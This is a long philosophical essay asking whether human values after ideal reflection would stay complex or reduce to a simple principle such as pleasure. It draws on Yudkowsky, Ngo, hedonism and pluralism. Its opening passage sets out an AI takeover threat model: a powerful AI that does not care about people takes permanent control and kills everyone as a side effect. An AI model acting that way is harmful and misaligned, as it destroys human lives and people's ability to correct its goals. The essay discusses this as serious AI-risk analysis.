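A powerful AI might kill everyone. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, Soares agreed with a summary of the book's argument along these lines. He said that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Instead of the third premise, this argument needs only the claim that it would be terrible if everyone now alive died. Reflection could overturn that claim only by leading people to accept their own deaths and their children's. Whether their values ended up complex or simple would not matter by itself.

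A few people do seem willing to accept it. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and took over. They respond that wiping out humanity would be a tragedy in its own right. They also write that the dispute over whether a future run by AIs could be good without humans doesn't seem important to the book's core argument.

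Losing control would be serious even if nobody died. People who don't yet know what they would want after reflection need to keep the ability to find out and act on the answer. An AI that took control permanently could remove that ability, whether the answer would have been a page of principles or a single one. The *Review* cites a mathematical result that, in a standard model of step-by-step decisions, someone with no idea which goal is right can't rule out losing at least half of the value they could have achieved.

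This makes it risky to commit early and suggests a remedy. The *Review* endorses a comment by Steve Byrnes that an AI that respected people's wish to stay in control would ask them before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then correct mistakes in its goals. Carlsmith similarly thinks that much of the danger in the fragility argument comes from assuming that one agent has unchecked power over everything. He thinks the problem is partly about the balance of power and would exist between humans too.

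The case for AI risk that Grace criticizes also includes the argument that developers don't know how to make a powerful AI pursue any particular goal, even one that people agreed was acceptable. There are also theoretical reasons to expect training to produce a different goal. This would be a problem even if human values after reflection were simple, although a simple goal might be easier to instill. If the AI's goal had nothing to do with human values, the result would be worthless by those values whether they were simple or complex, as in the paperclip example.

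Yudkowsky and Soares also make claims about the distant future. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they say that the effects of a rogue superintelligence would very likely reach beyond Earth. They call the resulting future a loss, but they don't judge it by present preferences. They write that by "valuable" they don't just mean valuable to people of the 21st century, and they call a civilization locked into present-day values dystopian. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* points out that humans sometimes change even goals that seemed final.

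Soares illustrates the loss with a parable about an AI that fills galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets say the same thing, so the shows are complex in the technical sense, but neither the puppets nor the AI feels anything, and there is no audience. Soares uses the parable to mock the hope that an AI with complicated goals would make a worthwhile future. His point holds whether or not human values are complicated, because a hedonist would also find the shows worthless. The strong thesis would matter again if the puppets were conscious and enjoyed every performance.

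## The view that reflection keeps many separate values

Defenders of the complexity thesis expect that people would still value many things besides happiness after ideal reflection. They think reflection would remove tics, grudges and factual mistakes but leave love, curiosity, fairness, freedom and much else that no short principle covers. A galaxy of happy puppets would be a loss only if they are right that people would still value something besides happiness. The oldest argument for the complexity thesis starts from the origin of human motives.

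### One criterion, many drives

Natural selection favors genes by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of themselves they leave, including copies in relatives. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why such a process didn't produce people with only one aim.

Such people would have sex only to reproduce, and they would never use birth control. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and they would give up candy as soon as it hurt their chances of reproducing. A woman past menopause would look after her grandchildren until she was sick enough to be a net burden, and then kill herself. Yudkowsky argues that a creature with no separate drive to eat would still eat, as long as it knew that starving creatures don't reproduce. It wouldn't need a drive of curiosity either, if it knew that ancestors who investigated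 things for no obvious reason had left more descendants.

Minds like this are possible in principle, but selection could not easily produce them. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century. Animals had been learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences, and no such animal could foresee that a child who eats fatty food now will survive the winter. Selection instead produced brains that found certain things rewarding, namely things that had tended to go with reproduction in the long run and that came soon enough after behavior for an animal to learn from them. An apple tastes good, so the animal only has to work out how to get more apples. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding, which was a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around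 one goal.

Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". People seek sugar, status and sex, love their children, and learn because they enjoy learning. They pursue these things even when doing so doesn't help them reproduce, which is why they buy chocolate, contraceptives and recordings of Bach.

Dai replied that this explains why people have the drives but leaves open which ones they would endorse. The post does contain one observation about endorsement, which is that people who learn about evolution don't usually decide to devote their lives to fitness. They learn something important about where their motives came from, and they still love their children and listen to Bach. This is weak evidence that reflection won't lead people back to the single criterion that shaped them, because fitness was never an attractive candidate. People who expect reflection to simplify values usually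 have something like happiness in mind.

Yudkowsky also suggests why single-minded aims don't appeal to people. Humans evolved tastes for novelty, complexity, elegance and challenge, which make a life spent maximizing fitness seem dull. He grants that these tastes have the same origin as everything else but doesn't think this counts against them. If he is right, the argument applies more widely than Dai allowed, since people would be judging their evolved drives by evolved standards. But elegance fits awkwardly on his list, because a taste for it is presumably one reason philosophers keep looking for a single principle behind all the others. Evolution could therefore have given people both the many drives and the wish to simplify them.

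One participant in the 2011 discussion of Dai's question tried to reconstruct the missing step. On this reading, Yudkowsky seems to expect that reflection would leave people wanting everyone to lead good lives, and he bases his idea of a good life on his own writing about fun, which draws on evolved motives. The participant found this plausible but didn't think it followed automatically. The same seems true of the evolutionary argument as a whole.

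### The odds against a simple core

Another participant argued that complexity should be the default assumption, whatever the details of human evolution. Someone could in principle build an agent to pursue any of many possible values, but only a few of those values are simple when written out in full, without referring to things that already exist in the world. For humans to have one of those few, their brains would need to be cleanly designed to pursue it. But human brains are full of accidental detail. Expecting all that detail to add up to a simple goal is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and form a regular grid.

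The participant called this an "antiprediction", meaning the position an unprejudiced person should start from before considering any argument for simple values. On this view, the idea that human values are simple initially deserves no more attention than the idea that the future should contain a perfect replica of the participant as of 1995.

The argument resembles Yudkowsky's counting bound, but it is better because it includes a claim about the process that produced the values. Its weak point is the inference from accidental detail in the brain to complex values. Tourette tics are accidental detail too, so the argument still needs the reason Dai asked for to think that much of the rest matters, even for people who would gladly discard it. The participant answered that something in the brain must be relevant, since people make decisions there, and that the relevant part is unlikely to be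 simple, because simplicity is rare.

A critic in the thread then asked why anyone should assume that simplicity is rare. Much of mathematics is simple in the relevant sense, so a defender has to show that minds are complex. Brains plainly are, but it is less clear that the results of reflection are, because reflection isn't a random draw from the contents of a brain. Air stays spread out because nothing pushes it into order, whereas water vapor freezes into regular crystals when it cools enough. People who reflect often try to bring their judgments under general principles, which might order their values as cooling orders vapor, and the antiprediction gives no reason to think that it wouldn't.

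Starting assumptions about the complexity of values also depend on metaethics. A commenter on Dai's earlier post, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, noted that if values depend on what humans happen to be like, they can get their complexity from humans, and Occam's razor is no objection. The commenter also found it natural to expect moral truths to be simple if they hold independently of humans, as moral realism claims. The commenter thought that people on LessWrong dismissed this combination of realism and simplicity much too confidently, and cited a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 27.7% toward anti-realism.

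The survey is a good reason for modesty about metaethics, but it gives little reason to expect simple values, because realists can believe in many independent moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes the belief in several basic values as independent of any particular metaethical view. Realism therefore allows for simple values without making them likely. The antiprediction is still a reasonable first guess, though a modest amount of evidence about reflection could overturn it.

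### Values that people would refuse to lose

Suppose someone offers a father a pill that would make him care equally about every child in the world. He has to decide by the values he has now, and by those values the pill would make things worse, because his daughter would no longer have a father who puts her first. He refuses, and more information about the pill wouldn't change his mind, since he already understands what it does.

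A participant in the 2011 discussion called such values "self-defending" and gave the examples of protecting loved ones and wanting varied experiences. The participant thought it fairly likely that some of the complexity of human desires would therefore survive reflection. They added that these values are not much more arbitrary than any version of hedonism precise enough to act on, so the two would probably survive or disappear together.

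The argument is strongest for love of particular people. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that parents don't direct their love at an "aggregate child collective". If they did, they could make up for sacrificing one child by benefiting another. A father who took the pill would give up an attachment that no amount of something more general could equal.

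One reply is that beliefs can be self-defending too. Someone convinced that every newspaper lies will take each correction in a newspaper as further proof. This makes the belief hard to change, but no more likely to be true. If moral views are a kind of belief, reflection might show that the father's partiality is a false theory, however firmly he holds it.

This reply is fully convincing only if values can be mistaken by some standard other than the person's own. If a person's reflective values are just the ones they would endorse by their own standards, a value they endorsed every time they examined it would have passed the only test there is. Many strong motives would fail that test. Fred hates Steve intensely but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, whereas the father is glad to love his daughter.

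Boredom is a harder case for this view. One participant in the discussion asked whether anyone, given enough time to reflect, would really give up boredom, sympathy for other conscious people, or the wish not to have an outside agent optimize them too hard. A second participant replied that people might, and said they sometimes wished they got bored less easily. When they asked themselves why a future without boredom put them off, they found an aversion to anything that looked too easy. Behind that aversion they found little except a wish to signal that they liked a challenge, and they didn't want to base their values on that wish. After enough thought, they became similarly unsure about the other two examples.

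The same participant objected to the word "discard". On their account, people start with intuitions and have to construct preferences from them, so they need a reason for including each candidate, not for excluding it. This reverses the burden of proof in the pill example, where the father's love is already one of his values and the question is whether he would remove it. Most parents could easily give a reason to include their love, but the person examining boredom couldn't give one for boredom. That is a problem for the larger case, because boredom is Yudkowsky's main example of a value whose loss would ruin the future.

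Values may also persist without anyone deciding to keep them. In *Ah Motiva 2*, the essayist tsvibt argues that a human value is a pattern spread across many parts of the mind, rather than a single concept or plan. A friendship, for example, includes a habit of noticing the friend's face in the street and skills that work best in the friend's company. If the friends drift apart, either can revive the friendship. One of them might see the other walking by and remember to care, or take up an old shared activity and notice the friend's absence. Even a taste for blueberries depends on knowing what blueberries are, which people learn by seeing and handling them.

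If that is right, people can't discard values one at a time, and it is hard to separate values from mere behavior as Dai wanted to. But tsvibt allows that the arrangement is partly temporary. A person could write down that someone is a good friend and keep the note somewhere they trusted, and that might be enough to preserve the value. Deliberate reflection produces something like these notes, which can be much shorter than the habits they replace.

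### Looking for a third option

The self-defending argument assumes that the father values his daughter for her own sake. A critic might say that people want most things only as a means to happiness, and that reflection would make them notice this. Yudkowsky generalizes his example of freedom and happiness into a test of such claims. To test whether people want A only for the sake of B, one looks for a third option, C, that would bring about even more B without A. In his example, A is freedom, B is happiness, and C is setting brains to maximum happiness. If people would still miss A when C is available, they wanted A for more than its contribution to B, even if A usually brings about B.

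Another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, applies this to a case where an unseen puppet master arranges people's lives. The people never find out, and they feel the same as they would have otherwise. Yudkowsky would still think humanity had done less well with its future than if people had reached the same outcome by their own efforts.

The test relies on people's present reactions, and this example shows how those could mislead. In real life, people who secretly manipulate others rarely do so for the victims' benefit. Some of the distaste for the puppet master may be ordinary distrust carried over into a story that rules out any harm. A reader who noticed this might stop objecting, or might not. The test therefore doesn't settle whether reflection would lead people to care only about happiness. It does suggest that to get there, they would have to stop valuing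 freedom for itself, and couldn't just notice that it had been a means all along.

Someone could also respond by choosing a broader B. Freedom may not reduce to happiness, but perhaps freedom and happiness both reduce to well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that "well-being" may name a group of things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. A theory on which only well-being matters would then be *monist* (recognizing one basic value) in name only. It would also be no simpler in Kolmogorov's sense, because a program would have to spell out everything the word covers.

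The philosopher Ruth Chang sees a dilemma for monists. A simpler account of the good explains less about the complicated choices people face, but a more complex one comes closer to *pluralism*, the view that there are several basic values. A monist therefore needs a single value broad enough to explain these choices. The test has ruled out narrow candidates such as happiness, at least as accounts of what people want now, but it can't rule out a candidate that nobody has proposed yet.

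### Regret after the right choice

Philosophers defended pluralism long before anyone stated it in terms of program length. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that people have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and repairing harm they have done. Each duty binds unless a weightier one overrides it. Ross thought that no deeper principle explains why all of these are duties.

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker argue from the regret people can feel after choosing well. Suppose the woman who promised something to a friend who has since died decides, with all the facts in front of her, that the happiness of several living people matters more this time, and breaks the promise. She may be sure that she chose correctly and still regret it. If happiness were the only value, her regret would be puzzling, since someone who takes ten dollars instead of five has no reason to mourn the five.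 The regret makes sense if fidelity and happiness are separate values, because the happiness mattered more but was a different kind of thing and didn't replace the fidelity she gave up.

Monists have an answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Thomas Hurka. Suppose someone must choose between giving five units of pleasure to one person and ten to another. Even if only pleasure matters, one can reasonably regret that the right choice leaves the first person with none. The encyclopedia objects that this isn't a *moral* loss on the monist's own theory, because only the total amount of pleasure matters morally, not who gets it. Hurka may have explained why people feel regret, but Williams and Stocker meant regret at having left something morally important undone. The encyclopedia calls this an impasse.

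A second dispute is about cases where no amount of one thing seems to make up for the loss of another. A monist can say that some things give less value each time they are repeated. The tenth donut gives less enjoyment than the first, while the tenth Johnny Cash song may be as good as the first, so no number of donuts could match the enjoyment of the songs. The philosopher James Griffin agrees that this happens but denies that it explains every case. He argues that a well-informed person might want a certain amount of one thing more than any amount of another, even if the second never lost its appeal.

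Monists can also appeal to the simplicity of their theory. A bare list of values seems to need an explanation for what is on it, and a single underlying value would supply one. Patricia Marino replies that an explanation with fewer principles is better only if it is true. If there are several values, a theory that includes them all explains more than one that leaves some out. Carlsmith raises a related doubt about the usual method of moral philosophy, which fits simple principles to intuitions roughly as a scientist fits a curve to data. This makes sense if the intuitions are imperfect evidence of true principles that exist independently. If there are no such principles, it is less clear why anyone should prefer the simple principles to the original intuitions.

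The regret argument is better evidence about reflective values than Frankena's list, because it starts with someone who already knows the facts and has thought about the choice. But it isn't decisive, because the woman's regret could be a useful habit that she would outgrow, as people sometimes outgrow guilt about harmless things.

A pluralist theory also need not be complex. Ross's original list had only seven duties, which might fit on a page. A monist theory can be much longer if it says that nothing matters except what a certain person desires, since a full statement of it would have to describe all of that person's desires. Most of the information in a view like Ross's is in how people weigh the duties against each other. Pluralists often say that no general rule determines these weights and appeal instead to practical wisdom, a faculty of judgment that Thomas Nagel says shows in individual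 decisions over time rather than in general principles. If that is literally true, a description of someone's values has to include either a great many verdicts on particular conflicts or a model of the judgment that produces them. Critics find the faculty mysterious, and a monist will suspect that it follows a rule nobody has managed to state.

### Truths that fit together and values that may not

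In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz gives a reason to doubt that such a rule exists. Factual truths are *systematic*, meaning they are consistent with each other and many of them follow from others. For example, if New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York.

Queloz borrows an illustration from Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid has an x in the left square of the middle row. Truths about the grid include that there is exactly one x, that it isn't in the top row, that it isn't in the bottom row, that it isn't in the right-hand square of the middle row, and that it isn't in the right-hand column. If somebody erased the last of these, a reader could recover it from the other four, which place the x in the middle row and rule out the right-hand square there.

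The same redundancy makes a list compressible. A program can leave out whatever it can derive, so a body of systematic truths may have a description much shorter than the full list. If truths about value don't support each other in this way, each has to go into the program separately. Queloz doesn't draw this consequence for the complexity thesis, because he is concerned with language models. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested that models can make up for gaps and errors in their training data because true things are all connected. Queloz argues that such connections would help much less with values than with geography.

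He bases the contrast on how people treat conflicts. Someone who finds that two of their beliefs about geography conflict concludes that at least one is false, and loses confidence in both until they find the error. When honesty and kindness conflict on a particular occasion, the person need not lose confidence in either. They have to judge which matters more in that situation, and they are left with regret about the value they overruled, or with a reason to apologize or make amends. Nagel explains the difference by saying that science and history describe a single world, so their truths have to fit together, whereas evaluative beliefs are "not part of the attempt to describe a single world".

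Queloz also argues from history. Present moral ideas come from many traditions that came together by accident, such as the ancient admiration for excellence and the Christian admiration for humility. It would be surprising if such a history produced a tidy system, so anyone who believes in one needs to explain how it arose. This is the antiprediction again, about culture instead of the brain, and it has the same possible reply, which is that reflection might explain the system. People have tried to organize their moral ideas for as long as there has been philosophy. Queloz would answer that some of this effort is misguided, because if values really do conflict, forcing them into a system gives people a less accurate view of what they value.

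His argument is explicitly conditional. If pluralists are right, values lack the structure that makes facts easy to extend and compress. This gives a monist little independent reason to become a pluralist. But he does identify a mistake in one common argument for simplicity, which is that ethics will find a few laws behind many phenomena because the sciences keep doing so. The sciences describe one world, and ethics may have no equivalent.

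### What long reflection would look like

If this view is right, people who reflected for centuries under good conditions would lose compulsions and hatreds like Fred's, and perhaps their low tolerance for repetition, but they would keep their many other values. Whenever somebody proposed a single principle to replace those values, others would find cases where following it meant giving up something they still cared about. They would amend the principle or learn to live with the conflict.

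On this view, people would also still feel regret after ideal reflection, even about choices they were sure of. Monists who explain moral regret as a leftover habit should expect it to fade as people understand their values better, while Williams and Stocker would expect it to last. Some decisions would also remain difficult even if people knew more. Chang thinks that some options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal, and that they stay that way once all the relevant information is in. In Queloz's example, someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting could list every consideration on both sides and still have to settle which considerations mattered more to them.

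The values that survived might look unfamiliar. A mind that keeps learning will meet situations that its old values never covered, and tsvibt argues that a value loses its influence if it can't be extended to them. He compares this to a parliament that doesn't understand a powerful new technology. Power passes to whoever does understand it, even if the parliament's procedures seem able to handle any question. Similarly, loyalty to friends would last only if people could work out what it required when friends could copy or merge their minds. After a thousand years of such extensions, a list of values could be as long as Frankena's but have little in common with it.

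The view would be hard to defend if people who reflected for longer consistently ended up with fewer separate values, especially if they hadn't started out wanting fewer.

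## The view that reflection leads to a short description

Someone can accept Frankena's list as a description of what people want now and still expect reflection to shorten it. Most of *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012), a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that present values are complex and hard to specify. Near the end, the paper suggests that people's values after reflection would be less accidental and "might be simpler and easier to specify".

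### Values that nobody chose

Muehlhauser and Helm think that people know surprisingly little about what they want. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. Very few of the men noticed the switch. The rest readily explained a choice they hadn't made, for example by saying they liked the woman's smile when they had picked a solemn face.

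People also have desires about their desires, as when Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Muehlhauser and Helm ask whether they would still want ice cream regularly if they could choose their preferences instead of getting them from evolution and culture. They expect reflection to remove such accidental desires, along with contradictions and desires that depend on false beliefs.

Two of their other examples point the opposite way. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Ryan has stopped desiring his wife after a brain injury and wishes he still did. If they could choose their desires, both men would add one. Muehlhauser and Helm also propose at one point to "extrapolate human values so that they are simpler, more consistent", which makes simplicity a goal of the procedure. A shorter list produced this way is therefore no evidence about what people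 would do if they reflected by their own standards.

Their most specific suggestion comes from neuroscience. The brain seems to have at least two ways of assigning value. A "model-free" system repeats whatever worked before, even if the situation has changed. A "model-based" system compares the outcomes of different actions, which takes much more computation. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people's choices are inconsistent because these systems compete, and that people who understood this would prefer the model-based one. That system might contain a consistent utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), hidden by habits from the model-free system. If so, researchers could use neuroscience to predict how those habits affect behavior and correct for them.

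If this is right, reflection could discard a whole system of valuation at once, much as people would discard Tourette tics. But a consistent utility function isn't necessarily short. The model-based system has to score outcomes, and it might use all eighteen entries on Frankena's list to do so. Muehlhauser and Helm list as open problems how to extract a coherent set of values from the brain and whether extrapolating those values would give a unique result.

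Dai's case for simplicity, which doesn't depend on how the brain works, rests on the proposal that people need a reason to include an intuition among their values, not a reason to exclude it. This rule makes long lists of values hard to defend, since most people can't say why they value novelty or beauty. But the rule can't apply to every value. If the reason for each value is another value, the chain must end in a value that has no reason, unless it goes in a circle or on forever. Someone who follows the rule will therefore look for a value that seems to need no reason, and the usual candidate is pleasure.

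### How debunking might leave only pleasure

Hedonistic utilitarians believe that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself, and that people should produce the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, counting everyone equally. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended this view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). To his dismay, he couldn't show that it was more rational than egoism, the view that people have reason to pursue only their own good.

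The philosophers de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argued that evolution breaks the tie. They used a *debunking* argument, which undermines a belief by showing that it comes from a process with no connection to the truth. They developed it in a 2014 book, whose tests for a reliable intuition appear in Schultz's review of *The Point of View of the Universe*. Their case for hedonistic utilitarianism has roughly four steps:

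1. A moral intuition is as reliable as possible only if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers reach it independently, and no process unconnected with the truth plausibly explains it.
2. Evolution would have made people favor themselves, their relatives and those they cooperate with, whether or not this partiality is justified. Intuitions in favor of partiality therefore fail the last part of the test.
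3. Helping strangers at one's own expense seldom helps one reproduce. The principle that everyone's good matters equally therefore passes, and people probably grasp it through reason, as they grasp mathematical truths that are no help in surviving.
4. On reflection, the only things that are good in themselves are desirable states of consciousness, or pleasure.

If all four steps are right, a single principle replaces the father's special concern for his daughter and nearly everything on Frankena's list. Hedonists can try to debunk other objections too. Most people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant illusions, but Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, attributes this refusal to an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

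The argument's defenders are cautious about it. In a reply to critics, *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), Singer and de Lazari-Radek call the case against egoism "persuasive but not decisive". In the book, they accept hedonism only if no desire-based theory of the good turns out to be satisfactory.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which reuses Singer and de Lazari-Radek's title, objects that evolution favors concern for oneself and one's relatives, which falls between egoism and impartiality. Crisp argues that egoism should therefore resist debunking just as well as impartiality does. Singer and de Lazari-Radek had answered an earlier version of this objection by pointing out that looking after oneself usually helps one reproduce, while helping strangers usually doesn't.

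Crisp has nevertheless moved toward their view. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants waste value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves or to someone else. He now finds the first group more clearly irrational. But the principle he finds undeniable is only that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness. A person could accept that and keep every other entry on Frankena's list. Crisp also thinks philosophers should suspend judgment when equally capable colleagues disagree with them, as many do on this question.

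### Whether pleasure would survive the same argument

A more serious objection is that debunking works just as well against the value of pleasure. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that if evolution explains any evaluative belief, it explains the belief that pain is bad. The philosopher Sharon Street observed that a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. If we give up this belief, the principle of treating everyone's good equally is useless, because it doesn't specify what is good for anyone.

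Kahane presents this as a dilemma. If the evolutionary argument defeats partiality, it also defeats the belief that suffering is bad. If hedonists reply that reason independently confirms that suffering is bad, parents can make the same claim about putting their children first. Hardly any utilitarian would welcome the result of applying the argument consistently, which would spare the ideals that evolution explains worst, such as a life of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God.

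To escape the dilemma, hedonists need a reason to trust the belief that pleasure is good more than other moral beliefs. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024), Sinhababu tries to supply one, starting from disagreement instead of evolution. When people disagree about an objective moral question, at least one of them is wrong, and people have disagreed about a great deal. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and nobody in the poem thinks the killings worth avenging. If error is that common, people should keep only the moral beliefs that come from a reliable process. Sinhababu argues that intuition, emotion and the search for reflective equilibrium aren't reliable.

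He makes an exception for *phenomenal introspection*, attending to what an experience is like. Someone looking at a lemon can tell that the experience of yellow is bright, and Sinhababu thinks people can tell in the same way that the experience of pleasure is good. Evolution would have made this ability accurate, as it did with eyesight, because animals that misjudged their own experiences would have formed false beliefs about their surroundings. On his view, the belief that pleasure is good is therefore a by-product of a reliable ability, even though evolution also gave people a motive to hold it.

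Kahane anticipated this reply. He grants that people have direct access to being in pain and to what pain is like, but denies that this gives them direct access to its badness, if badness is an objective fact about what people have reason to avoid. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith also rejects the claim of special access. The comparison with the lemon seems circular, because "this feels good" and "it is good that this exists" are different claims, and a critic will accept only the first as a report of experience.

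Even if Sinhababu is right, the result may not be one simple value. He argues that people should doubt, rather than deny, values other than pleasure. Someone who still thought friendship might matter could reasonably want to protect it, and a description of what they wanted would have to mention friendship. Sinhababu also allows that pleasures may feel good in fundamentally different ways, in which case, he says, introspection would support several kinds of goodness. Each kind, even if there is only one, would still need to be defined.

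### How simpler values replace older ones

People can also simplify their values without deciding that any of them came from an unreliable source. In *Value systematization*, AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes how an agent might come to see its old values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He is mainly concerned with whether AI systems might do this to their own goals, but he bases the idea on people. He compares it to how physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

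Ngo thinks that people who simplify their values balance simplicity against *conservatism*, the wish to preserve the values they already have. Scientists similarly have to balance simplicity against fit with the data when they simplify their beliefs. Some changes simplify a person's values while preserving most of them. A person who cares about family and neighbors may come to care about people everywhere, and someone upset by many separate harms to nature may come to think of themselves as an environmentalist. Utilitarianism, Ngo's clearest example, preserves much less. Utilitarians start with roughly the same intuitions as everyone else but end up overriding many of them. He thinks it appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

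An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on this balance. Suppose the woman who made a promise to her late friend is choosing among three sets of principles. The shortest is a single principle that takes 20 bits to state and overturns 10 of her moral judgments, including the one about the promise. A moderate set takes 65 bits and overturns 2 judgments. A full set takes 95 bits and overturns none. The lengths are measured relative to the concepts she already has, in line with Ngo's view that a value is simple or complex relative to an agent's picture of the world.

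Let *c* be the number of bits of extra length she would accept to avoid overturning one judgment. The length plus *c* bits per overturned judgment is then 20 + 10*c* for the single principle, 65 + 2*c* for the moderate set and 95 for the full set.

| Cost per overturned judgment | Single principle | Moderate set | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 50 | 71 | 95 |
| 10 bits | 120 | 85 | 95 |
| 20 bits | 220 | 105 | 95 |

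The single principle is best when *c* is below about 5.6, the moderate set between about 5.6 and 15, and the full set above 15. The woman's judgments are the same in every case, so caring more about keeping them could by itself make the description of her values almost five times as long.

Debunking arguments can be understood as attempts to lower *c*. If she became convinced that all ten judgments came from the same unreliable source, she might find giving up all ten little worse than giving up one. If, like the father offered the pill, she never wanted to lose a particular judgment, she would set *c* so high for it that no shortening of the description could make up for its loss.

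A commenter on Ngo's post asked why anyone would make such a trade. Someone who values three things for their own sake may find a simple principle that roughly covers them. The principle is a useful shortcut, but the person still values the three things. Similarly, someone who loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy because that helps them both. That wouldn't mean they had started to love everyone, and they would presumably check from time to time that Alice and Bob were better off.

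Ngo replied that the old values are usually not precise enough to preserve unchanged. People who value both honesty and kindness often have no settled view of what counts as a lie, or of what to do when the two conflict. A broader principle settles those questions, and in doing so can change why they value honesty. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that is useful.

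This explains why people would revise their values, but not why they would make them simpler. Another commenter pointed out that a person can settle a conflict by adding an exception, such as "in this situation, kindness wins". The commenter compared moral judgment to chess, in which players' rules become more detailed and gain exceptions as they become experts. Each exception makes the person's values clearer but also makes their description longer. So people who want clear answers don't have to choose the shortest theory that provides them.

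### Narrower values, and tastes that stay as they are

Ngo also describes the opposite process, *value concretization*, in which values become more specific. For example, a person who wanted to do good in general may come to care mostly about one cause, and someone who valued friendship in general may come to care mostly about a few particular friends.

He thinks the two processes can work together. Suppose all but one of an AI's values merge into a single broad value. The leftover value then accounts for a large share of the remaining complexity, so dropping it would make the whole much simpler. If people reflected this way, they might lose a value just because it didn't fit with the others. But concretization can also make the description of a value longer. "Friendship" is one concept, while a full account of why someone loves four particular people might have to describe all four and much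 of what they have been through together.

Ngo expects people to simplify some of their values more than others. They have a strong urge to systematize their moral views, but hardly anyone tries to derive a taste for olives and a taste for mangoes from a common principle. He suggests that morality is different because it begins with extending concern from one's own welfare to other people's, which is already a kind of systematization. A commenter suggested that the urge may be strong mainly among educated Westerners, who picked up the habit from science.

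If Ngo is right, moral philosophy could find one principle and still leave people with complex values. Much of Frankena's list, including beauty, adventure and novelty, looks more like taste than morality. So does ice cream, which makes it an awkward example for Muehlhauser and Helm. People might decide they could do without ice cream, but they seldom feel that their tastes in food need organizing. A hedonist would answer that they don't, because people already value food for the pleasure it gives. That answer works fairly well for ice cream but less well for adventure, if people want to have really climbed the mountain and not just to enjoy the feeling of having done so.

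### Whether simplicity is evidence

Every version of this view gives simplicity some weight, so Carlsmith's doubt about preferring simple principles to the original intuitions applies to all of them. A participant in the 2011 discussion similarly said that the usual arguments for Occam's razor apply to facts and not to values.

In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, the philosopher Zhao develops this doubt in detail. He uses the term "radical moral theorizing" for the attempt to find a consistent, simple and explanatory moral theory even if it contradicts many existing judgments. He argues that its most natural justification requires *moral realism*, by which he means that there are moral truths in a demanding sense, whether or not they depend on human minds.

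A realist can treat simplicity as evidence. When two students hand in identical essays, it is far more likely that they worked together than that they wrote the same words independently, and Zhao applies similar reasoning to morality. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, each of which might be wrong or permissible. If pluralism is true and the ten duties are unrelated, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns of right and wrong. If a single feature makes acts wrong, and there are twenty candidates for that feature, there are at most twenty patterns. A pattern that fits one of the twenty candidates is therefore about 51 times as likely if there is a single feature (1/20 compared with 1/1,024). This calculation assumes that all 1,024 patterns are equally likely under pluralism, which a pluralist could dispute.

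Realism also gives *c* a definite meaning. In the woman's case, suppose that each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, and that each of her judgments has an independent probability *p* of being mistaken. The most probable theory is then the one with the lowest total cost when

c = log₂((1 − p)/p).

If a tenth of her judgments are mistaken, *c* is about 3.2 bits and she should accept the single principle. If one in a hundred is mistaken, *c* is about 6.6 bits and she should accept the moderate set. She should keep the full set only if fewer than about one in 33,000 is mistaken. Real judgments aren't independent and nobody knows *p*, but this model helps explain a disagreement that Zhao describes. Ross thought the basic duties were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, so he had little reason to give up any of them for a simpler theory. Michael Huemer, another realist, thinks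 ordinary moral intuitions are often mistaken and favors revising them much more.

Zhao argues that without moral truths, there is no common measure for weighing fit against simplicity. Simplicity might still break a tie between two theories that fit a person's judgments equally well, but nothing determines how many judgments are worth overturning for a simpler theory. Giving up realism also weakens the debunking argument. As Kahane notes, if moral judgments don't have to match independent facts, it is no objection that evolution shaped them without regard to such facts. The father's partiality then survives debunking along with the value of pleasure. The monist therefore seems to need realism both to discredit the rival values and to justify preferring a short theory.

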